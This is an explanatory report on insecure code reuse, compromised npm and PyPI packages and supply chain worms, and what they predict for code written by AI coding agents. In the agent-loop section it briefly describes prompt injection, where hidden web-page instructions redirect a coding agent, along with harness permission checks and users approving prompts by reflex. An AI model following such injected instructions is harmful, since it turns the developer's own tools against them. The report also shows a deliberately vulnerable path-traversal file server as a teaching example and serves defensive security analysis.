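# What insecure code reuse and software supply chain attacks predict for AI-generated code

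## How outside code enters software, and what changes when an agent brings it

Software reuse means building a program partly from code that other people wrote. *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 count in which 96% of 1,067 codebases contained open-source code. Reuse saves a great deal of work, but reading all the borrowed code closely would use up much of the saving. Programs therefore take in other people's mistakes along with their code, and occasionally code that is deliberately harmful. Researchers have measured for years how often this happens when people reuse code. Coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands in a loop to finish a programming task, now do much of the same work. It is an open question how well the findings about people predict what happens when agents reuse code.

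### Three routes into one small project

Suppose a developer is building a booking page for a tennis club. A member types a name, and the page looks up that member's bookings in a database. The developer has forgotten how to write the lookup, so they find an answer on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and paste six lines of it into the project. A piece of code copied from a forum, a tutorial or another project is called a snippet. Stack Overflow (2021) logged every copy command on its site for two weeks and counted 40,623,987 of them. One in four visitors to a question copied something within five minutes of arriving. The log covers only copying, so it doesn't show how many of those lines ended up in a working program.

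Suppose the six lines build the database query by inserting whatever the member typed directly into a command in SQL, the language that most databases use. Someone who types a fragment of SQL in place of a name can then read other people's bookings, or delete them. This common mistake, called SQL injection, is CWE-89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of types of weakness in software and hardware. MITRE's *New to CWE* uses another entry as its example, CWE-798, which covers passwords and keys that a programmer has written into the source code. A CVE (for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a numbered public record of one vulnerability in a particular product, so a specific case of SQL injection gets a CVE number once it is public, as OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains.

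Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the organisations that issue CVE numbers should not give one to a vulnerability in a product that was never publicly available. Much copied code is in software of this kind. To find and count the flawed snippets there, researchers have to search the code for CWE weakness types, because no list of CVE records will contain them.

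The tennis club's booking page also needs a web server, which few people would write from scratch. The developer types `npm install express` to install Express, a popular web framework, as a package from a registry, a public service that hosts packages. The JavaScript registry, npm, held over 3.5 million packages in July 2025, according to *Detecting and Characterizing Low and No Functionality Packages in the NPM Ecosystem* (2025). Express is now a dependency of the project, meaning a package by other people that the project downloads and runs. The same command adds Express to the manifest, the file that lists the dependencies the project's developers have requested, which is `package.json` in a JavaScript project.

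Manifests usually give a range of versions. Copes's *The package-lock.json guide* gives the example `"fastify": "^5.6.0"`, which accepts any release from 5.6.0 up to but not including 6.0.0. Two people who install from the same manifest a week apart can therefore end up with different code. To prevent this, npm generates a lockfile, which records the exact version of everything it installed. According to npm's manual page, *package-lock.json*, later installs can then produce an identical set even if newer versions have come out.

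A developer who installs Express also receives packages they didn't ask for, because Express has dependencies of its own, and some of those have others. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) examines 50 of the npm packages that other packages most often rely on. On average, they declared 30.9 direct dependencies and brought in another 52.8 indirect ones, which their manifests don't list. These numbers vary widely between packages and include tools that only the packages' own developers need, so a project that installs one of these packages will usually receive fewer dependencies. The paper also calculates the ratio of indirect to direct dependencies for each project. This ratio averages 4.32 on npm, 1.50 on PyPI, the registry for Python, and 24.70 on Maven Central, the main registry for Java, where the average project declares about five packages and receives about 75 more.

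Robinson and colleagues compared the direct and indirect dependencies of a random sample of 1,077,946 npm packages with public vulnerability databases. Of these packages, 21.6% had at least one known vulnerability somewhere in their dependency network. An attacker could not necessarily exploit all of them, because a program that never calls the flawed function may still be safe. Seven vulnerabilities accounted for a quarter of all cases.

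In the same data, a fix arrived on average about four years and eleven months after the first vulnerable version, and the vulnerability was publicly recorded some 19 days after the fix. For most of that time, a developer could have checked every database and found nothing. This report therefore uses the term "known-vulnerable version" only for a version whose vulnerability was already on record when someone chose it, because a careful person could have avoided it.

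Code in a package can also run before anyone starts the program. An install script is code that runs when the package is installed, usually to do routine work such as compiling a component written in C. For years npm ran these scripts automatically for every package in the dependency tree. *npm's defaults are bad* (2026) describes how an attacker used this against axios, a widely used package for making web requests. The attacker published a harmless package called plain-crypto-js, replaced it eighteen hours later with a malicious version, and made it a dependency of a tampered axios release. Installing that release was enough to put a remote-access trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of a computer, on the developer's machine. Axios had become a compromised package, which is a genuine package into which an attacker has put malicious code.

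npm 12, released in July 2026, does not run dependencies' install scripts unless the project explicitly allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). Earlier versions still run them by default. Malicious code can also sit in the ordinary part of a package and run when the program loads it.

The last route is a shell command, an instruction that a person types or pastes and the computer carries out directly. The developer of the booking page probably began with some. The Express setup guide has four, which make a directory, move into it, create the manifest with `npm init`, and install Express. These are harmless in themselves, although the last also brings in the packages. Other guides give the reader a single line that downloads a script and runs it. A command takes effect immediately, with all the rights of the user who entered it,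 and may not leave any trace in the project's files for a colleague to notice.

### Three kinds of harm

The flawed database lookup is an honest mistake in accepted code, and it may sit in the booking page for years without consequence until somebody finds and exploits it. In the axios case, an attacker planted malicious code that began doing harm on installation. A command can cause damage even without a flaw or an attacker, as when someone runs a correct instruction to delete files in the wrong directory. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, as Willison quotes it, lists data loss and system corruption among the risks of letting the model run arbitrary commands.

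Each kind of harm can arrive by more than one route. A snippet can be malicious, most flaws in packages are unintentional, and one careless command can install a compromised package.

The harms also leave different records. The CVE Program's rules forbid assigning CVE IDs to general-purpose malicious code, though a genuine product that someone has altered to make it malicious may qualify. CVE records therefore mainly document honest mistakes and cover planted code incompletely. Automatic checks can also miss planted code. The command `npm audit`, which runs with every `npm install` according to npm's *About security audits*, requests a report from the registry of known vulnerabilities in the project's dependencies. This helps with flaws already reported, but not with a newly uploaded malicious version that nobody has reported yet. Damaging commands appear in neither CVE records nor `npm audit`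 reports.

### The agent's loop and its two checkpoints

A language model on its own only produces text. What turns it into a coding agent is the harness, the program around the model that runs its commands and decides which of them need permission. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With the two checkpoints added, it goes like this:

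1. The developer describes a task, and the harness sends it to the model along with instructions and a list of available tools.
2. The model answers with a request for a tool call, for instance to run `npm install express`.
3. The harness checks the request against its permission rules. It may run the command, refuse it, or show the developer a permission prompt and wait.
4. If the command runs, the harness appends the output to the earlier text and sends everything back to the model, which returns the cycle to step 2.
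5. When the model replies with a message and no further request, the turn is over.
6. Someone may then read the changed files before merging them into the project. This is code review.

Steps 2 to 4 can repeat hundreds of times in a single turn. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run anything the user could run from the terminal, including package managers.

Suppose the tennis club's developer hands the next feature, cancelling a booking, to an agent. All three routes now run through the agent's loop. The model writes the database lookup from what it learned in training, so there is no forum page with a date and a comment warning that the answer is unsafe. The model also picks the packages, and may pick a hallucinated package, one that does not exist in the registry. It writes the shell commands too, sometimes after reading a setup guide on the web. An attacker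 can hide instructions in a web page for the model to follow, an attack called prompt injection that hardly exists with human readers. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns of it for anyone who gives Codex network access or web search.

How often a person is involved at step 3 depends on the product and its settings. By default, Codex on a developer's own machine works inside a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces. It can edit files and run commands within the project without asking, but must ask before editing files elsewhere or running a command that needs the network, such as one that downloads a new package. Claude Code used to rely more heavily on prompts. In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default, in which a second model, a classifier, reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky. Anthropic made the change because users approved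 97% of permission prompts, many of them apparently by reflex, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show how many harmful ones users approved.

Code review has changed less, at least in principle. OpenAI advises developers to treat an agent's work like any other pull request (a set of changes proposed for merging) and to read through the differences. Anthropic says that teams that leave Claude Code running overnight still get finished pull requests to review in the morning. However, they may not read them closely. Unreviewed acceptance means merging code or allowing a command without reading it closely.

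Even an attentive person sees only part of what happens. The permission prompt for `npm install express` shows those three words but not the code of the several dozen packages that the command installs. The reviewer at step 6 sees the agent's own code and the new lines in the manifest and lockfile, but normally not the contents of the packages. By then, any install script that the project allows has already run on the developer's machine. If a command deleted something outside the project, the review will not show it. Code review is therefore a reasonable defence against a flawed database lookup, but it comes late for planted code, and protection against harmful commands depends almost entirely on step 3.

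### Four links from accepted code to harm

The evidence comes from very different kinds of study, but it can be organized around four quantities: how much outside code a project accepts, what share of that code is bad, what share of the bad code passes the checks, and what share of the bad code that passes is then exploited. Multiplying the four gives a rough forecast of incidents. "Outside code" has to include commands as well as anything a model writes, since the developer did not write that either.

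The last link differs for each harm. An honest mistake in the booking page hurts nobody until an attacker finds it, and many such mistakes are probably never found. Planted code involves an attacker from the start, so much of the exploitation can happen at installation. A damaging command needs no attacker, and the harm depends only on whether it destroys anything the developer cannot restore.

Rates measured for human code reuse predict agents' results only if each of these links works the same way for both, and that needs evidence for each link. There is reason to doubt all of them. Agents may bring in more code. Anthropic reports that auto-mode users on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests, though the people who chose that mode may already have been busier. A model may have learned insecure patterns from the same forum answers that people copied, or it may write more secure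 code than the average answer. The links can also affect each other, because a reviewer with twice as much code to read has half the time for each line. And if thousands of developers use the same model, they may get the same flaw or the same invented package name, which would give attackers more reason to look for each one, as has always been true to some degree of popular snippets.

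## How insecure snippets spread: measurements of apps and repositories

When many developers copy the same flawed snippet, the flaw ends up in unrelated programs. Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, searched 1.3 million Android apps for code from Stack Overflow. They found security-related snippets from the site in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps had at least one insecure snippet. Only about 30% of the security-related snippets on the site were insecure, and the share of affected apps was so much higher mostly because of one very common piece of code.

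### From forum posts to Android apps

Fischer and colleagues worked in five steps:

1. They downloaded every Stack Overflow post as of March 2016 and kept those with the "android" tag, about 819,000 questions and 1.17 million answers.
2. They extracted the code and kept only snippets that call a library for cryptography, secure connections, certificates or access control. This left 3,834 distinct snippets.
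3. Two reviewers labelled the 1,360 snippets that came from answers, and a third settled disagreements. They marked a snippet insecure only if it was obviously so, for example because it used an outdated cipher or a fixed encryption key.
4. They trained a classifier on these labels, using only the words and symbols in each snippet, and applied it to the whole set. In the best test run it caught 65 of 84 insecure snippets and wrongly flagged 7 of 188 secure ones. The total came to 1,161 insecure snippets, or 30.3%.
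5. They converted snippets and apps into a common format and compared how data flows between the instructions. A match required a similarity of at least 0.91 out of 1, along with the same constants and the same security functions. About a quarter of the snippets had too many errors to convert, so the search left them out.

The researchers downloaded 1,305,820 free apps from Google Play between October 2015 and May 2016. Of these, 200,672 contained a security-related snippet and 196,403 contained an insecure one.

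An app counts as insecure if even one of its snippets is insecure, so apps with several snippets push the rate up, but not nearly enough to explain 97.9%. If each snippet in an app had an independent 30% chance of being insecure, an app with *k* snippets would contain at least one insecure snippet with probability 1 − 0.7^*k*, and reaching 97.9% would take about eleven snippets per app.

The main reason is that some snippets are far more common than others. One insecure snippet turned up in 180,388 apps, 92% of all the apps with an insecure snippet. An app's TrustManager normally checks the certificate that a server presents to prove its identity. The snippet replaces the TrustManager with one whose methods are empty, so the app accepts any certificate. Someone on the same wireless network can then pose as the server and read the traffic. Developers sometimes want to skip the check during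 testing, and an earlier study that Fischer and colleagues cite found that some forgot to turn it back on before release.

All the other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941 apps, or 3.4% of the total. Without the empty TrustManager, the share of apps with an insecure snippet would fall by more than three quarters, while the 97.9% figure would fall less. By subtraction, 20,284 apps had a security-related snippet but no empty TrustManager, and 16,015 of these (79%) still had an insecure one. Another insecure snippet, which uses the AES cipher in a weak mode, was also very common, appearing in 18,000 apps.

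The study is stronger evidence that this flaw was common than that developers copied it from Stack Overflow. Fischer and colleagues matched the TrustManager by its method names, because empty methods contain no code to compare. A developer who wrote the same empty methods independently would have counted as a copier. Most apps with insecure connection code matched a snippet from a question (182,659 apps), and far fewer matched one from an answer (22,040). People who ask a question often post their own code, so some of the snippets may have come from apps. The researchers concede that they cannot prove where the code originated, but they point out that snippets with more views turned up in more apps.

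Insecure snippets, including the empty TrustManager, spread even when comments on the site warned about them. Snippets with warnings appeared in more apps than those without, probably because more people copy and criticize popular posts.

### How the denominator changes the rate

Verdi, Sami and colleagues (2019) found a far lower rate in *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples*. They manually reviewed 72,483 C++ snippets from ten years of Stack Overflow answers against the CWE list. Each snippet had already appeared in at least one GitHub project. Only 99 snippets (0.14%) were vulnerable, and these had spread to 2,859 GitHub projects, an average of about 29 per snippet.

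The C++ and Android rates have different denominators, so they don't show that C++ programmers post much safer code than Android programmers. Verdi and colleagues divided by all reused snippets, most of which presumably do nothing sensitive, while Fischer and colleagues first excluded snippets that didn't use a security library. About 1.3 million of the Android posts contained code. Dividing the 1,161 insecure snippets by that number gives 0.09%, which is close to the C++ rate. The true Android share must be higher, since nobody checked the other posts for flaws.

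| What the researchers counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure Android snippets (Fischer and colleagues) | 3,834 security-related snippets | 30.3% |
| The same snippets | about 1.3 million Android posts with code | 0.09% |
| Vulnerable C++ snippets (Verdi and colleagues) | 72,483 snippets reused on GitHub | 0.14% |
| Apps with an insecure snippet | 200,672 apps with a security-related snippet | 97.9% |
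| The same apps | all 1,305,820 apps | 15.0% |
| Apps with an insecure snippet other than the empty TrustManager | all 1,305,820 apps | 3.4% |

The 97.9% also depends on which apps are counted. It excludes a group of apps that matched snippets calling a security library for a harmless purpose, such as using a hash function to organise data. In total, 506,922 apps matched a snippet that the classifier rated secure, and most of these matches were of this harmless kind. Including all 506,922 apps in the denominator would put the share with an insecure snippet below 39%.

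These rates are all correct, but they measure different things. The low ones apply to a snippet picked at random, while the 30% applies to code for a security-related task. The 30% is also an average, and the rate varies widely by task. For encrypted connections, 183,268 apps had an insecure snippet and 441 had a secure one. For hash functions, 14 apps had an insecure snippet and 4,012 had a secure one.

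### Whether the findings lasted

People edit old posts on Stack Overflow and add new ones, so a measurement from 2016 may no longer describe the site. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) repeated six earlier security studies on newer copies of the site's data, and four of them gave significantly different results.

The changes went in different directions. In a study of Python answers, the share of questions with at least one insecure answer fell from 18.1% to 4.9% over four years. In a study of C and C++, the number of snippets with weaknesses rose by 158% while the total number of snippets rose by only 30%, although Jallow and Bugiel also used a newer version of the analysis tool, which may explain part of the rise. A tool for finding insecure posts was originally reported to be right about 91% of the posts it flagged, but in the replication it was right about only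 11%. Edits to the site may not explain all of that drop, because even on data from the original period the tool flagged more than twice as many posts as originally reported.

The study by Fischer and colleagues and a 2018 follow-up were the two whose findings still held. Jallow and Bugiel could not rerun the original classifier, so they traced 2,370 of the labelled snippets to their posts and read the edits. By September 2023, users had fixed only nine of the 687 insecure snippets in this set, or about 1.3% in seven and a half years. They suggest that few people on the site know enough cryptography to spot such mistakes. Meanwhile, users had posted another 24,767 answers on similar topics, which nobody has labelled.

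This supports the claim that insecure snippets stay online for years, but it does not update the app figures, because Jallow and Bugiel did not search any apps. They also left out the C++ study by Verdi and colleagues, because other reviewers might judge the same snippets differently.

### One flawed file server, from 2010 to the chatbots

Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, followed a single snippet from its early copies to the projects that use it, and then tested whether chatbots reproduce it. The snippet is a small web server in Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside the browser. It sends visitors whatever file they ask for, and in simplified form it looks like this:

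```js
http.createServer((req, res) => {
  const asked = url.parse(req.url).pathname;     // such as /logo.png
  const file = path.join(process.cwd(), asked);  // site folder + request
  res.end(fs.readFileSync(file));                // send the file
}).listen(8080);
```

Suppose the tennis club's site is in the folder `/home/club/site`. A request for `/logo.png` returns the logo. But in a file path, `..` means "go up one folder", so a request for `/../../../etc/passwd` leads out of the site folder and returns the list of user accounts on the machine. This is called path traversal (CWE-22). An attacker can use it to read any file that the server program can read, including one that exposes the program's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords. If the server loads whole files into memory, as this one does, an attacker can also crash it by requesting a special file that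 never ends.

The flaw is hard to notice with the obvious test because browsers and, by default, the command-line tool curl remove the `..` parts before sending a request. An attacker can use a program that leaves them in.

The oldest copy that Akhoundali and colleagues found was posted in 2010 on GitHub's site for sharing snippets. A developer commented in 2012 that it was vulnerable. Another raised the same concern in 2014, and someone replied that they had tested the code and it was safe. Commenters had the same argument again in 2018. By then the pattern had also spread to Stack Overflow, several programming courses, and Mozilla's documentation for web developers, which included it from 2015 until a correction in 2022. One of the Stack Overflow pages has had more than 758,000 views. Readers could have learned about the flaw from the comments, but the commenters who warned about it never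 posted a working attack to prove it.

To find out how many projects had the flaw, the researchers searched GitHub for files containing the typical function names and found 40,546 projects. An automatic code checker flagged 8,397 files in these projects as possibly vulnerable, and the researchers tried to run each file in an isolated container. About 3,900 did not start. For the rest, they placed a marked file outside the site folder and tried to fetch it over the web, which worked for 1,756 projects.

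The count of 1,756 is a reliable minimum, because GitHub's search returns only some of the matches, and nine of the 30 most popular projects that had failed to run proved vulnerable when the researchers started them manually. It is still less than one in 100,000 of GitHub's 254 million public repositories. The count also shows only that an attack would work, since the study did not look for real attacks. Some maintainers said they used the code only for development or testing.

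The researchers then sent full details and a proposed fix to the maintainers of 464 projects. They mostly chose recently active projects with more than five stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Maintainers fixed 63 of the projects, or 14%. The rate was 42% among the 31 very popular projects whose maintainers the researchers contacted privately, and about 11% among the 433 that received a pull request. The typical fix added five lines. Some maintainers mistook the messages for spam, and others had abandoned their projects. Most of the 1,756 projects never received a report because they were too obscure or no longer active, and the repair rate among those is probably lower.

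Finally, the researchers asked chatbots to write a simple file server without third-party libraries. They attacked each of the 80 answers they collected, and 76 (95%) were vulnerable. When they asked for a secure version in the same conversation, 42 of the 80 new answers were still vulnerable. When they asked for a secure server from the start, 56 of 80 answers were vulnerable.

Akhoundali and colleagues don't date this test, but the models they name are old. GPT-3.5 powered the first ChatGPT in late 2022, and Microsoft introduced the Copilot modes they tested ("creative", "balanced" and "precise") in 2023. These percentages therefore aren't reliable estimates for the models of late 2026. The request was also unusually likely to produce the flaw, because a developer who can use libraries would normally let a framework such as Express serve the files.

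The researchers conclude that the snippet has contaminated the models' training data. That is plausible, given how often the snippet appears online, but the test doesn't prove it. The code above is the most natural way to write such a server for anyone who hasn't thought about `..`, so a model could have made the same mistake without having seen the snippet.

### Copied files and forks that miss the fix

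Developers also copy whole files, and sometimes whole projects. The original is usually known and maintained, so a fix often exists, but it may not reach the copy.

*File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) looked for identical files in a random sample of commits (saved sets of changes) from across open-source software. The researchers identified 690,500 apparent copy events, though they judged 29% of these to be generated files or coincidences. Only 4.3% recorded where the file came from, and 2.0% recorded a version. The median age of the material when copied was 155 days.

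In a separate search, He and colleagues started from files with known CVE vulnerabilities and found 17,314 commits that had copied such a file. In 88% of these, the developers had placed a third-party library directly in their own project. Such a copy has no entry in the manifest, so tools like `npm audit` cannot connect it to the public record of the vulnerability. Developers later added the exact corrected file in 47% of the cases. In up to 84%, they at least changed the vulnerable file, though this may not have removed the flaw. Where the researchers could date both events, the copy was changed a median of 640 days after the original project fixed the flaw. One library for processing 3D scans kept a flaw from the compression library zlib for nearly nine years.

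These repair rates are hard to compare with the 14% for the file server, though they look much better. The study by He and colleagues could count changes made many years later, and a project could get the fix by updating its copy of a library for some other reason. The maintainers of the file servers, by contrast, had to act on a message from a stranger.

A fork is a copy of a project, including its history, that people develop separately. In *Did You Forkget It?*, Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues (2026) used Software Heritage, a public archive with more than 5 billion commits, to trace the histories of 7,162 repositories with known vulnerabilities. They marked a fork as potentially vulnerable if it contained the commit that introduced a flaw but not the one that fixed it, and found 2.2 million such forks.

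Most of those forks probably matter little, since many developers create a fork only to propose a change, then abandon it. Lefeuvre and colleagues therefore checked 195 pairs of a fork and a serious vulnerability by hand, all from popular repositories. The fork contained the vulnerability in 135 pairs (69%), and maintainers confirmed nine. One example is PANDA, a tool for analysing how programs behave, which began as a fork of the machine emulator QEMU. QEMU fixed a serious vulnerability from 2019, but PANDA had long since diverged from it and did not receive the fix.

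### What carries over to generated code

The measured prevalence of insecure snippets describes what people posted on a forum, so the rate for generated code needs its own tests. As with the snippets, that rate should depend on the task. Because most code has nothing to do with security, a flaw rate for all generated code would look reassuringly low, as the C++ rate does. A forecast needs separate rates for code that handles encryption, logins, file paths or database queries.

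With AI-generated code, a model's usual answer to a request takes the place of the popular snippet. If that answer is insecure, the number of affected programs depends on how often people request the code and how many accept the answer. Reuse can be very uneven. In the Android study, one insecure snippet appeared in more than four times as many apps as the other 1,160 combined. An average flaw rate could therefore be a poor guide to the damage. A new model version might also start or stop producing a common flaw in thousands of new projects at once.

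Slow repair is the pattern that applies most directly to AI-generated code, because it depends largely on the people who maintain a project and much less on who wrote the code. Generated code may even be harder to repair, because a copied file has an original that someone else may fix, whereas code that a model wrote for one project has no original, no manifest entry and usually no CVE record. If researchers discover that a model has been writing a flawed file server for a year, there is no list of the projects that accepted it.

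Coding agents could also make repair faster. In the path traversal study, GPT-4 wrote patches that passed the researchers' automatic checks for about 1,600 of the 1,756 projects. Maintainers merged 46 of the 433 patches the researchers submitted. Too few people were willing to look at the fixes, a problem developers might avoid by letting agents find and repair old flaws. Without evidence that many developers do this, a forecast can reasonably assume that most flaws in small projects stay there for years.

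## How often registry packages are compromised, and for how long

A flawed snippet can stay in a project for years, but a malicious release of a popular package usually disappears from the registry within hours. It can still be downloaded many times before it is removed. In March 2026 an attacker added code that steals passwords and keys to LiteLLM, a Python library for calling language models. The malicious releases were on PyPI for two hours and 32 minutes and had more than 119,000 downloads, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight npm packages that attackers had published since August 2023. More than three years later, together they had only a third as many downloads as LiteLLM's malicious releases. The eight packages were malicious from the start, while LiteLLM was a genuine package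 that many programs already used.

### Two ways to reach a victim

An attacker who publishes a new package has to get someone to install it. One method is typosquatting, choosing a name that resembles a popular package's name. If the tennis club's developer types `npm install expresss` and an attacker has registered that name, the developer gets the attacker's package. OpenSourceMalware's *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape* gives the example of `events-channel`, an npm package that mimics the popular `events` module.

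Another method, dependency confusion, exploits the names of packages that a company uses internally. For example, a company might keep a package called `club-payments` on its private registry. If an attacker publishes a package with the same name on npm, a badly configured package manager may download the attacker's version. In both cases a careful person might notice the problem, because the package has an odd name or comes from the wrong place.

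A compromised package has the right name and comes from the right publisher's account, so checking either won't reveal the attack. Attackers usually get in by stealing a maintainer's credentials. In July 2025, attackers built a copy of PyPI's login page that passed everything a visitor typed on to the real site. They tricked four users this way (PyPI, 2025) and then uploaded two malicious releases of num2words, a package that spells out numbers. Other packages depend on num2words, and Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, puts its indirect reach at more than 300,000 a day.

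Some attacks combine the two types. In the axios case, a compromised release delivered plain-crypto-js, a new package that had been harmless at first. OpenSourceMalware finds that attackers increasingly start with a harmless version to avoid detection.

Most malicious packages are malicious from the start. In most weeks of the first quarter of 2026, account takeovers made up less than 10% of the packages reported to OpenSourceMalware. Their share jumped in March and again in May, when a few large attacks compromised hundreds of genuine packages.

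### What the published counts include

Counts of malicious packages for 2025 differ by a factor of more than sixty. GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* reports 7,197 malware advisories for npm. The security company ReversingLabs found more than 10,000 malicious packages across several registries, about 90% of them on npm, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages* reports that another company, Sonatype, counted 454,648, but 56% of these were "repository abuse", which includes packages that try to get people to click on spam links.

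| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | npm malware advisories | 2025 | 7,197 |
| ReversingLabs | malicious packages on all registries it covers | 2025 | over 10,000 |
| Sonatype | new malicious packages, including spam | 2025 | 454,648 |
| ReversingLabs | malware on PyPI | 2025 | 891 |
| AWS | malicious npm packages | April 2026 | 619 |

The last row comes from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, which sends its findings to OpenSSF's public collection of reports on malicious packages. By mid-May 2026, AWS had identified 188,538 malicious npm packages. At April's pace, finding that many would have taken 25 years, so most of them must come from periods with far more discoveries. A yearly total from this data could depend mainly on whether the year includes one of those periods.

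Growth rates are a little more consistent. GitHub's advisories rose by 69% from 2024 to 2025, and ReversingLabs' count rose by 73%. GitHub published more advisories in 2022 (7,433) than in 2025, but it added a backlog of older malware that year. On PyPI, ReversingLabs' count fell from 1,575 cases in 2024 to 891 in 2025. That decline may not have lasted, since OpenSourceMalware saw steady growth on both npm and PyPI from January to May 2026.

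Academic datasets are less useful for estimating rates. *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (2025), a study of malicious Python code, lists one dataset of 9,503 malicious PyPI packages and another of 14,271 packages, of which 7,127 are malicious. About half of the second dataset is malicious because its makers wanted a balanced set of examples, so that proportion doesn't show how common malicious packages are on PyPI.

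### From a count to a risk

Sonatype's total equals about 13% of the 3.5 million packages on npm, although it also covers other registries. That percentage overstates the chance that any given install is malicious, because a few well-known packages account for a very large number of installs and most malicious packages get few. Estimating risk from the count requires a denominator, and there are several possible ones.

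One possible denominator is the number of new packages or versions. PyPI gained more than 130,000 projects and 3.9 million files in 2025, according to its review of the year (PyPI, 2025). If all of ReversingLabs' 891 cases were separate new projects, about one new project in 146 was malicious. Measured against new files, the rate is about one in 4,400. The first rate matters to a person or agent installing unfamiliar new packages, but very little to someone who installs only Express.

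Another measure is the number of downloads, which PyPI used for LiteLLM. The package normally has 15 to 20 million installs a week, or roughly 1,700 a minute. At that rate, about 260,000 installs would have happened while the malicious releases were up. Those releases were downloaded 119,000 times, so PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installs didn't specify, or "pin", a version and got the latest one.

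Over a whole year, those 119,000 downloads would be about one in 7,600 installs of LiteLLM. So the average risk per install is low, even for a package known to have been compromised. The risk was close to zero on almost every day, but for a couple of hours anyone who fetched the latest version was nearly certain to get a compromised one.

Download figures can overstate the number of victims. An automated build system may download the same package many times a day, so 119,000 downloads means fewer than 119,000 victims. Reports on npm attacks often give a package's usual downloads across all versions, which can be far higher than the downloads of the malicious ones. In August 2026 attackers compromised keyv, a data storage library that had more than 600 million downloads in the previous month, according to Elastic Security Labs (2026). The first malicious release was 6.0.0, so a project whose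 manifest accepted only 5.x versions would not have installed it.

The number of affected organisations would be the most useful figure, but it is the hardest to get. Integrity360, a security company, names six businesses affected by the keyv attack, including Deliveroo and ServiceTitan. Others must have been affected but have not noticed or have not said so.

### How long malicious releases stay up

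The table gives exposure windows, the time between a malicious version's publication and its removal, for some of the best-documented compromises. The figures for LiteLLM and telnyx, a library for a telephone and messaging service, come from PyPI's own post-mortem. Most of the others come from security companies such as Vulners, whose *PT-2026-41973* is the source for guardrails-ai, a library that checks the output of language models. A dash means these sources give no figure.

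| Compromise | Registry and date | Exposure window | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud, first two waves | npm, September and November 2025 | different for each of 1,000+ packages | – |
| LiteLLM | PyPI, March 2026 | 2 h 32 min | 119,000+ of the malicious releases |
| telnyx | PyPI, March 2026 | 3 h 42 min | – |
| guardrails-ai | PyPI, 2026 | about 2 h | – |
| keyv and related packages | npm, August 2026 | different for each of 400+ packages | about 2 billion a month for all versions |
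| Microsoft Agent Framework | PyPI, November 2026 | 45–55 min | 41,000 a week for all versions |

Microsoft Agent Framework is a set of tools for building AI agents, distributed on PyPI as `agent-framework`. On 17 November 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions, 1.26.1 at 20:35 UTC and 1.26.2 at 21:08. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) reports that both were gone by about 21:30, while *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (KBY Technologies, 2026) relays an estimate of 21:20. Someone had restored the clean version between the two uploads, but the attacker could still publish after the first malicious release was removed. As of 22 November, Microsoft had not explained how the attacker got in.

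Both releases added a small file that Python runs every time it starts, so the code could steal credentials even if no program used the framework. The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026) reports that starting pip, Python's package installer, was enough to trigger the code.

The damage was probably small compared with other attacks of this kind. At 41,000 downloads a week, the package would have had about 200 downloads in 45 to 55 minutes, some of them of older, clean versions. The attacker collected the stolen data through a free web service, which Read established had captured at most 50 requests. That limits how many victims' data the attacker received, but more machines may have run the code.

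An exposure window consists of the time until someone notices the compromise and the time the registry then takes to act. For LiteLLM, the first report reached PyPI after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and the quarantine followed 1 hour and 12 minutes later. For telnyx, reports from trusted users triggered an automatic quarantine, but the whole process still took longer than for LiteLLM. When attackers took over npm packages to redirect cryptocurrency payments, more than four hours passed between the first malicious releases and npm's acknowledgement of the attack, according to a timeline by the security company Snyk.

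Automatic scanning can be much faster. Elastic's monitoring raised an alert about keyv at around 5:39 a.m. US Eastern time. If that was summer time, the alert came about four minutes after the first malicious release, which SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) puts at 09:35 UTC. But in September 2026, npm's scanning missed four releases containing already documented malware, according to *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026).

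These exposure windows are probably shorter than average. Malicious versions of popular packages tend to be removed fastest because many people watch those packages, as OpenSourceMalware notes. PyPI says it handled 66% of malware reports in 2025 within four hours and 92% within a day, but those times are counted from the report, and an obscure package may be online for months before anyone reports it. No table of exposure windows can include compromises that nobody has discovered.

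Removing a malicious version from the registry also doesn't remove it from the machines that downloaded it, and the attacker can keep using stolen credentials until the victim replaces them. Replacing them can be risky too. Some recent malware checks every minute whether a stolen GitHub token still works and deletes the user's files if it doesn't, so the victim has to remove the malware before replacing the token.

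### Worms: one stolen credential, many packages

A developer's machine often holds the credentials for publishing that developer's own packages. An attacker who compromises one package can steal these credentials from its users and then compromise their packages too. PyPI describes such a chain of attacks, in which the attacker got into LiteLLM and telnyx after an earlier compromise of Trivy, a tool that scans software for security problems.

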